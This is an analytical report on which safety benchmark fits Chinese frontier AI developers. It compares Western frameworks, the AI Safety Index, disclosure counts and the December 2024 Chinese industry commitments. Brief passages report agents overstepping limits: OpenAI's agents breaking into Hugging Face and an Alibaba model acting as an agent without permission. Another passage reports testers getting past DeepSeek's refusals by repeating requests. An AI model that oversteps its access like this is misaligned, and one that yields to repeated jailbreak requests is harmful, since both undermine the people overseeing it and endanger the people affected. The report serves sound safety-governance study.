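# Which safeguard benchmark should apply to Chinese frontier AI developers

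## The question and the developers it concerns

Several Chinese companies build AI models that trail the strongest American ones by a few months, and most of these companies let anyone download their models. The models carry some catastrophic risk (the risk of mass-casualty or society-wide harm), chiefly from biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over AI. A safeguard is any measure that makes severe harm from a model less likely. Examples include testing before release, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, guarding it against theft, and not releasing it at all. People disagree about which benchmark to use in judging whether a Chinese developer's safeguards are good enough.

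The question comes up with every large release. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, opened its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying developers and promised to publish the full model by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). That left twelve days for anyone who had to judge the release. Even someone who knew about every test Moonshot had run and every filter it had built could not have called them adequate without a standard to compare them with, and the available standards give different answers.

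### The developers

Seven companies matter most. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has close ties to Tsinghua University. Moonshot makes Kimi. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 for its R1 model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that R1's efficiency startled investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history. MiniMax is in Shanghai. These four are young firms built around AI. For Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, models are one business among many. Developers worldwide use Alibaba's Qwen models, ByteDance is the company behind TikTok, and Tencent runs WeChat.

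Three prominent companies from other parts of the Chinese tech industry have begun developing their own language models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. The phone maker Xiaomi already had a model near the top of the rankings in October, when Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, listed it among those that Kimi had just overtaken. A benchmark that fits only two or three well-known start-ups would soon exclude much of the field.

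### How far they trail the leaders

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the American frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that merges many tests into one score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement.

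The lag also depends on the test, and it is longer for hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, knowingly or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

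These estimates cover models that anyone can download, and China's strongest model may not be one of them. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of its November flagship, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the company's own charts, the model scored well below Kimi K3.1 on one coding test and slightly above a strong Claude model on another. These mixed results give no reason to think the true gap is much smaller than the estimates suggest. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four.

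A fair estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models trail the best American models by about three months in general ability and about half a year in hacking. A Chinese model is therefore less dangerous on its release day than the best American model available, but about as dangerous as an American model that came out earlier the same year, and people have already had to decide what precautions that earlier model needed.

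### Why most of them publish the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many Chinese labs first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and later released open-weight models of their own.

Their reasons for releasing open weights are mostly commercial. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that open release brings a start-up attention, which helps it find investors and staff. Chips are scarce in China because of American export controls, so a company that struggles to serve users while training its next model benefits when other people run the current one on their own machines. Alibaba can also hope that Qwen users will buy its cloud services. The strategy has spread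 Chinese models, which made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But Stanford HAI called the long-term viability of these business strategies uncertain and saw no guarantee that the government's support for open models would last.

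Users also benefit from open models, which they can run privately, adapt, and rely on to stay the same. Supporters of openness add that it helps people defend against attacks. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, filter requests, ban users, fix weaknesses as they are found, and withdraw the model as a last resort. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Refusal training stays in the model, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. Sometimes asking again is enough, as when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks but complied after testers repeated the request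 a few times. An open-weight model's safeguards therefore depend almost entirely on what the developer does before release, including whether it decides to release the model.

### What safety law means by "good enough"

Safety regulators have long had to judge precautions where zero risk is impossible, and British law has an unusually explicit test for this. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the Court of Appeal's 1949 ruling in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly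 disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm takes a precaution when the benefits exceed the costs. Under this test, the firm must take it even when the costs are somewhat larger. No court has settled how much larger they can be, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors do start from rules of thumb: costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, up to twice when the risk is low and ten times when it is high. The safety magazine SHP reports that Lord Mance, in the *Baker* case, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Two dissenting judges in the same case referred to the test, and HSE still applies it.

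In practice, inspectors usually start by comparing the firm with relevant good practice, meaning the precautions that a regulator already expects of a competent operator in the field, rather than with the calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) treats good practice as a minimum. A firm that prefers another method has to show that the risk is no greater under it. Good practice can come from an official code, a standards body, a trade federation, or an unwritten practice established across an industry, provided that HSE recognises it as satisfying the law.

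"Best practice" is usually a standard above what the law requires. HSE warns its inspectors not to assume that because a few employers have adopted a very high standard, everyone else must. This counts against holding all AI developers to the practices of the most careful one. But where a technology is too new to have settled good practice, HSE expects a firm to follow what practice there is and then consider what more it could do, with a presumption that it will do it. Where one accident could harm large numbers of people, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that the accident is unlikely.

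HSE has no power over a model that a company releases in Beijing, but its method still applies, and it shows how much depends on the choice of benchmark.

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends 20 expert-days before release testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The world's most careful developer spends 100, the median developer spends 15, and the law where the first developer is based requires no such test.

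| If good practice means | Days expected | The firm's 20 days | What the firm still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| the leader's practice | 100 | 80 too few | that its other measures protect people equally well |
| the industry median | 15 | 5 more than needed | that further testing would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| the local legal minimum | 0 | 20 more than needed | nothing, if obeying the law settles the matter |

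The firm has done the same work in every row. It fails in the first row, passes the minimum in the second but still has to make an argument about cost, and would have passed in the third without testing anything.

Suppose the 80 extra days of testing would cost $400,000 and lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 100,000. The expected benefit is $10 billion divided by 100,000, or $100,000, so the cost is four times the benefit. If the firm may skip measures that cost more than twice their benefit, it can skip the extra testing. If the threshold is ten times, it has to do the extra testing. The result also depends on the probability estimate. At one in a million, the benefit falls to $10,000 and the cost is 40 times as large, so the firm can skip the testing under either threshold. At one in 10,000, the benefit is $1 million, which is more than the testing costs. It is doubtful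 that anyone can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so a firm that wants to skip the tests can nearly always choose an estimate that lets it. Where good practice exists, HSE does not let firms use cost-benefit analysis to undermine it, but for AI someone first has to define good practice.

### Four questions for any yardstick

A rule can be strict and well enforced without covering catastrophic risk. Webster describes Chinese regulation of domestic AI services as unusually well developed, especially for political censorship and monitoring. Outsiders can infer little from compliance with such rules about whether a model would help someone attack a power grid.

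One consideration in choosing a benchmark is whether it requires anything before release. This matters for open-weight models because the publisher cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already hold. A factory owner, by contrast, can often fit a better guard rail later, and British law requires such upgrades where they are reasonably practicable. A benchmark that relies on monitoring and correction after launch may suit a chatbot on a company's own servers, but it leaves out most of what matters for downloadable weights.

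Open weights help outsiders check compliance, but only partly. UK AISI could test DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models itself, but the weights alone do not show which tests the companies ran before release or what results would have led them to withhold the models. Outsiders have less evidence about a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that Alibaba said it had removed training data aimed at boosting the model's attack skills and had added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Outsiders can query the finished model through Alibaba's service, but they must rely on the company's account of what went into the training.

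In Britain, a practice counts as good practice because HSE recognises it, and HSE can act against a firm that falls short. No body has that authority over AI developers worldwide. Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, and he infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, quotes the policy researcher Mark Witzke, who thinks Beijing may come to find such models too dangerous to release as they approach the cyber and biological risks of the leading American ones. The US government has less power over Chinese developers, and its voluntary review of frontier models did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web.

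There are six candidate benchmarks. The first is the practice of leading Western developers, much of which is written down in frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The second is the set of commitments that Chinese companies made through their own industry alliance in December 2024. The third is China's binding rules for generative AI services, which companies must satisfy before they launch a service to the public. The fourth is the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. The fifth is a risk framework for frontier developers written by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing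 consultancy on AI safety. The sixth is a standard shared across borders, which would have to come from European law or international agreements.

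## Western leaders' safeguards and how Chinese developers score against them

People who want to hold Chinese developers to "Western practice" usually mean that of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have published and since revised frontier safety frameworks. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also have frameworks, but Mistral, the top European developer, does not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This benchmark is therefore the practice of a few leaders, and some Western companies fall well short of it.

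### How a leading framework works

A developer writing a framework first names the dangerous capabilities and works out how they could lead to catastrophe. The lists differ by company. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic tests whether a model can do AI research without human help and whether it would scheme against the people overseeing it.

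The developer then sets capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two. A model reached "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needed stronger safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well.

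In dangerous-capability evaluations, the Western leaders test both the finished model and a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, adding supporting software so that this version performs as well as it can. Testing only the finished model can understate its capabilities, because a model that refuses every question about toxins may still contain detailed information about them. Helpful-only testing matters even more for open-weight models, since users can often remove the refusals themselves.

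A human uplift trial measures the danger more directly, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. Suppose 50 volunteers with no training in biology try to plan a laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 5 succeed. Another 50 use the model, and 20 succeed. The model has raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. If the framework requires stronger safeguards after a rise of 20 percentage points, this result triggers them. If it only prohibits "significant" help, the company decides whether the rise is significant after seeing the result, when the product is already finished. The Future of Life Institute reports that few thresholds are numerical and that none of the nine companies it assessed had run an uplift trial on its flagship model.

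A model that crosses a threshold needs a stronger tier of safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, limit what users can get out of the model. Others protect the weights from theft. Google DeepMind ties its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and the reviewers who graded the frameworks approved of this.

Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The company also publishes evidence, usually in a system card, which is a report on a model's abilities and the tests it went through. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute cites Mythos as a system that Anthropic judged too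 consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. Given how far their models lag in hacking, Chinese developers could expect to face a similar decision around the end of 2026.

The three frameworks differ most in who has the last word and in what happens when competitors are less careful.

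| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal authority | a Responsible Scaling Officer | a Safety Advisory Group, which company leaders can override | unclear which body could stop a release without the executives |
| Outside checks | outsiders review its risk reports and whether it followed its procedures | outside testers, whom it offers payment | outside testers, whom it offers payment; no audit of the framework |
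| If competitors are less careful | it will consider a pause, where it once pledged to pause alone | it may adjust its requirements | it has in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments |

Only part of this applies to a company that publishes its models' weights. Such a company can name dangers, set thresholds, run tests and report the results, as Anthropic does. But its filters and its security against theft no longer help once the weights are public. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer can withhold the weights or try to remove the dangerous ability before release, for example by retraining the model without the data it learned that ability from.

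### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Safety Frameworks covers the documents described above. Current Harms combines results on public safety benchmarks with a company's record on privacy, incidents and military work. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, and Information Sharing covers what a company publishes and which voluntary schemes it has joined.

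The institute's staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts grade it. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert grades only some of the domains, compares companies with a fixed standard rather than with each other, and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages them within each domain, then averages the six domain scores for the overall score.

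| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
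| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute seems to round averages down when it assigns letter grades, so a developer can earn a little credit and still get an F. Z.ai's six letter grades average about 0.57 on the institute's scale, but its overall score is 0.88.

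The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the three leaders and everyone else. Since then, Z.ai has dropped from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba has stayed at D-. Changes in method may explain part of the drop, because the July edition added a reviewer and two indicators, one on major incidents and one on military use. The lower grades therefore may not mean that Z.ai and DeepSeek became more careless within seven months.

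### What the grades show about Chinese developers

All three Chinese companies score far below the best Western one and below the middle of the Western group, which lies between Google DeepMind's 2.01 and Meta's 1.32. But Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than xAI and Mistral, so both would meet a benchmark set at the level of the weakest Western developers.

However, the overall grades rank the companies misleadingly for catastrophic risk. In the two domains that bear on it most directly, xAI has a D- for Risk Assessment and a D for Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba each have an F and a D-. The two Chinese companies rank above xAI overall mainly because xAI failed Current Harms, after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images, including of children. That failing is serious, but it is weak evidence of whether a developer would notice that its model could help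 with a biological weapon.

Z.ai and Alibaba come closest to the leaders in Current Harms, where both have a C- against a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This domain relies less than the others on company documents and more on outsiders' tests of the models. The narrow gap is mildly encouraging, but it would be wider if lawsuits over suicides and self-harm had not lowered OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades. Passing the safety benchmarks also does not show much, since reviewers described it as clearing "basic functionality".

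A Chinese company could fairly object to some of the indicators. Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators record whether a company has taken part in the following: the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the 2024 Seoul AI summit commitments, the institute's own survey, and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and the last two reflect the institute's priorities at least as much as a company's safeguards. But these indicators do not explain the results. By the letter grades, Anthropic leads Z.ai by 1.98 points across all six domains and by 1.92 without Information Sharing.

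The Future of Life Institute also tried to avoid judging Chinese companies by American habits. For each domain, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and guidance so that they would not mistake a shortage of published company policies for a lack of controls. If anything, this seems to have helped the Chinese companies, since the institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It criticised all three for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, an approach described in the report as "complete passivity".

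### What DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose

DeepSeek has no published framework and did not answer the institute's survey. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral are the only companies for which the institute listed no progress. Outside Information Sharing, DeepSeek received an F in every domain except Current Harms, where it received a D- and its benchmark results were among the worst. The index does not cover DeepSeek's newest model, V4, which the company released after the institute had chosen what to assess. But UK AISI easily got past V4-Pro's refusals, which suggests that DeepSeek's low grade reflected weak safeguards as well as missing documentation.

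Alibaba has no framework either, and it did not answer the survey. But reviewers found its benchmark results stronger than expected and credited its openness about its models' tendency towards misalignment. They noted that both the Qwen team and the company's security department work on safety. They also thought the company properly handled an incident in which one of its models acted as an agent without permission. On the negative side, they cited its retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, which could affect whether staff feel able to raise other concerns.

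Alibaba's record shows that a company can report awkward findings about its own models without having a written policy on which findings would stop a release. Alibaba described its precautions for Qwen4-Max in November, too late for the July index. Those precautions also apply to only one model and don't set a threshold that would bind the company on its next one.

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers, but it still got an F for Risk Assessment.

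The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that all these grades share a basic weakness because companies control what they disclose. This makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safeguards, and a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing may score little better than one that never tests. The institute cannot check what companies tell it, and it did not try to grade how well they protect model weights because they rarely publish anything about it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the grades rest largely on public material.

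The index also leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent, a large part of the Chinese field, so it cannot show whether the three companies it grades are typical.

### The count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, covered more of the field but asked a narrower question, whether developers had published safety results for their models. Its October 2026 review examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*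 (2026), which adds that the companies could have tested in private.

Antipov (2026) explains in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that a result counted only if it was public, specific and tied to a particular model version. It could concern harmful answers, attempts to get round a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would not qualify. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, and presumably came with some safety information but no matching result.

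SemiAnalysis found nine results published at launch and 16 published later, after a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. If a model's weights are downloadable, publishing a bad result that late can only warn people about a dangerous model they already have.

Antipov reports that four of the nine launch documents described how safely the model behaved, and only three included tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Z.ai's document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of these catastrophic risks.

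The percentages are easy to misread because they depend on what counts as a release. A developer that publishes one model in six sizes, each in a basic and a chat version, adds twelve releases to the total. If it tests only the largest chat version and publishes the result, its disclosure rate is one in twelve, about 8 percent, even though it tested the version most likely to be dangerous. A small model that runs on a phone does not need the same biological tests as a flagship. The count also goes back to 2021, when models were far weaker and catastrophic misuse was a more distant worry.

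But the share of models with a result at launch stays low even after a generous correction. If only one release in ten was a distinct major model, there were about 86 of them. If all nine launch results belonged to those 86, the share would be about 10 percent instead of 1.1. It would reach half only if the nine companies had produced just 18 major models among them since 2021, or two each, which is far too few for companies that release at this pace. The age of the older models does not explain the low share either. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and are mostly recent, 93 percent had no published result.

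SemiAnalysis did not apply the same count to any Western company, so the study cannot show that Chinese developers disclose less than Western ones. Google, Meta and Mistral also publish many small models and successive versions, and the same rule might give them low rates too. The AI Safety Index is better for comparing countries, despite its subjective grades, because it uses the same questions for both groups. The count is more useful for its absolute numbers: over more than five years, nine large developers published a total of three launch documents with any test of cyber or biological capabilities.

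Direct tests of models avoid the problem of private testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether common tricks can get round refusals. Readers can use the index to compare a secretive developer with an open one on equal terms. For open-weight models, though, a high score is little evidence of what the model could do without its refusals.

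### Whether the leaders deserve to be the yardstick

The leaders' own grades are poor. No company in the July index scored above a C+, and the best grade in Existential Safety was a D+. Reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the risks of that period went largely unexamined. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their product as the safer choice when products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

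OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The next month, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had the best-regarded tests but failed to prevent this serious intrusion, so a Chinese developer that copied those tests could not count on doing better.

The leaders' promises have also weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, and that some had made their conduct depend on competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of slowing down or pausing, but they would do so only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

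This makes the benchmark partly circular. If a Chinese company releases a model without a safeguard that its American rival has promised to use, the rival can invoke the clause about competitors and drop the safeguard too. The Chinese company then matches a leading Western developer's practice only because its own release led that developer to lower the standard. Evaluators can avoid this by using a leader's framework as it stood on a fixed date, or the precautions a leader took when its own model first reached the same level of ability. The second option also allows for the lag, because it compares a Chinese model with an American model of similar ability rather than the newest one.

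If a leading company has tested a helpful-only version of its model for biological and hacking abilities, invited outsiders to test it and published the results, others can hardly say that this is impossible. The leaders' intrusions and broken pledges do not change that, but they do show that copying the leaders may not be enough.

Some of the leaders' practices, such as Anthropic's use of outsiders to review its risk reports, are still too rare to be required of every developer under HSE's method. Published frameworks are more common. Five of the nine companies in the index have one, including xAI, which wrote down thresholds even though it failed the index overall and had no evident safety team of any substance. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek would find it hard to argue that they can't do the same. But writing a framework takes little effort, and reviewers considered xAI's thresholds effectively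 non-binding because nothing connected them to its release decisions. The more demanding requirement is to test for dangerous capabilities before launch and base the decision to release the model on the results. Chinese developers can at least do the testing, as shown by three of the nine launch documents that SemiAnalysis found.

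## The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

Most of China's large AI developers have already promised to test their models before release. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body. Using these commitments as the benchmark would hold the companies only to their own promises, so they would have little basis for objecting that foreigners had imposed the standard.

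### Who launched and signed the commitments

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of China's industry ministry. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. The commitments are formally self-regulation, but they are closely linked to the ministry.

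Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories are listed by legal name, which makes some well-known companies hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the start-up 01.AI also signed. The other nine were Huawei, the payments company Ant Group, the security company 360, four older AI firms (iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm), China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

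Moonshot is the only one of the seven main developers not on the list. StepFun, another start-up that builds large models, is also missing. One of its founders, Zhu Yibo, signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and Western scientists calling for global red lines on AI behaviour, but he signed as an individual.

### The six commitments

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of *anquan* testing can cover anything from leaked passwords to dangerous advice. The details of each commitment are therefore a better guide to what it covers than its heading.

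Under the first commitment, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety and sets up specialised teams to assess risks. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines", sets out how it will identify and reduce risks, and manages risk from development through deployment. It also takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models. Each company chooses its own baselines, and the text does not link them to severe harm.

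The second commitment is to test models before every release or update, using red-teaming experts who attack a model as a malicious user would. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Businesses use models in these fields, and a wrong answer about a drug dose or a contract can do real damage. But a company could test all of these areas thoroughly without testing whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent.

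The third commitment covers data. Companies promise to look for data poisoning, in which someone slips corrupted material into the training data, and to deal with it promptly. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop their models from revealing business secrets or users' private information.

Under the fourth commitment, companies monitor and protect the hardware and software their AI systems run on. They hold regular penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in, and prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities.

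Under the fifth commitment, on transparency, companies agree to disclose their safety measures and describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. They also agree to tell the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others".

Finally, companies promise to research frontier safety and share the findings. The examples given are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Of the six commitments, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it commits companies only to studying the problem, not to withholding a model that shows it. None of the six mentions biological or chemical weapons, or cyberattacks carried out with a model's help.

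### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments had secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). According to Concordia AI, three Chinese firms had signed by early 2025.

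The table compares the AIIA text with the Seoul terms as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | set thresholds for unacceptable, severe risks | set "realistic" risk baselines |
| If risks cannot be reduced enough | do not develop or deploy the model | no promise to stop |
| Published framework | publish one before the next summit, in France | disclose safety measures; no framework or deadline |
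| Outside testing | red-teaming by outsiders as well as staff, and incentives for outsiders to report flaws | expert red-teaming; no mention of outsiders |
| Protection of weights | guard proprietary and unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | general infrastructure security; no mention of weights |
| Open source | no separate clause | "appropriate" safety measures |

The first two rows matter most for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer finds, before release, that people with no hacking experience can get working attack code from its model in 30 of 100 attempts. A Seoul signatory should already have decided what result would be unacceptable. If its limit is 20, it must bring the number down or withhold the model, but if its limit is 40 it can go ahead, because companies also set their own limits under the Seoul terms. An AIIA signatory with the same result has to take measures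 it considers appropriate. It could add some refusal training, warn users in the documentation and publish the weights without breaking any clause.

Singer suggests an economic reason for the missing red lines. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth, and after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, it may not want to appear to overregulate them. This explanation is plausible, but Singer is guessing at the government's motive.

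Seoul signatories can withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share more with governments or other trusted bodies. The AIIA text has no such exception, but companies hardly need one because its fifth commitment is so general.

Protecting weights matters less for companies that release them, but it still matters between the end of training and release, and for models they withhold. The AIIA's infrastructure commitment might protect weights in practice, since keeping intruders out of a company's servers also protects the models stored there. However, the commitment covers the systems used to deploy AI and does not address theft by staff.

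The AIIA text is more explicit about open source, which makes sense because many of the signatories publish their weights. But "appropriate" could mean anything from removing dangerous training data to attaching a licence. In July 2025 CAICT launched a separate initiative on open-source safety with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles as establishing safety standards, securing open-source infrastructure, encouraging responsible use and promoting international collaboration. These principles give a developer little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe to publish. The Seoul promise not to deploy never singles out open models, but it could be stricter on this point if a company counts publishing weights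 as deployment.

American companies made a further promise on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, signed an agreement at the White House, as China National Radio (2026) reported. Companies that train or deploy frontier models are to have internal controls, a team to run them, an independent outside reviewer, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. They are also to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers in particular. The agreement is voluntary and has no penalties, though President Trump called it morally binding. On paper, it widens the gap between the American and AIIA commitments on outside review and on naming specific dangers.

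### What the signatories have disclosed

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

CAICT and the AIIA published the results in July 2025, around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on a website with short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called the summaries relatively generic and found that they gave no detailed insight into what individual companies did. Such a list might show that red-teaming is common among the signatories, but not whether DeepSeek had done any before releasing a given model.

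The website also listed five new signatories, which brought the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of large models, so the additions did little to extend the commitments to the companies that matter most for catastrophic risk.

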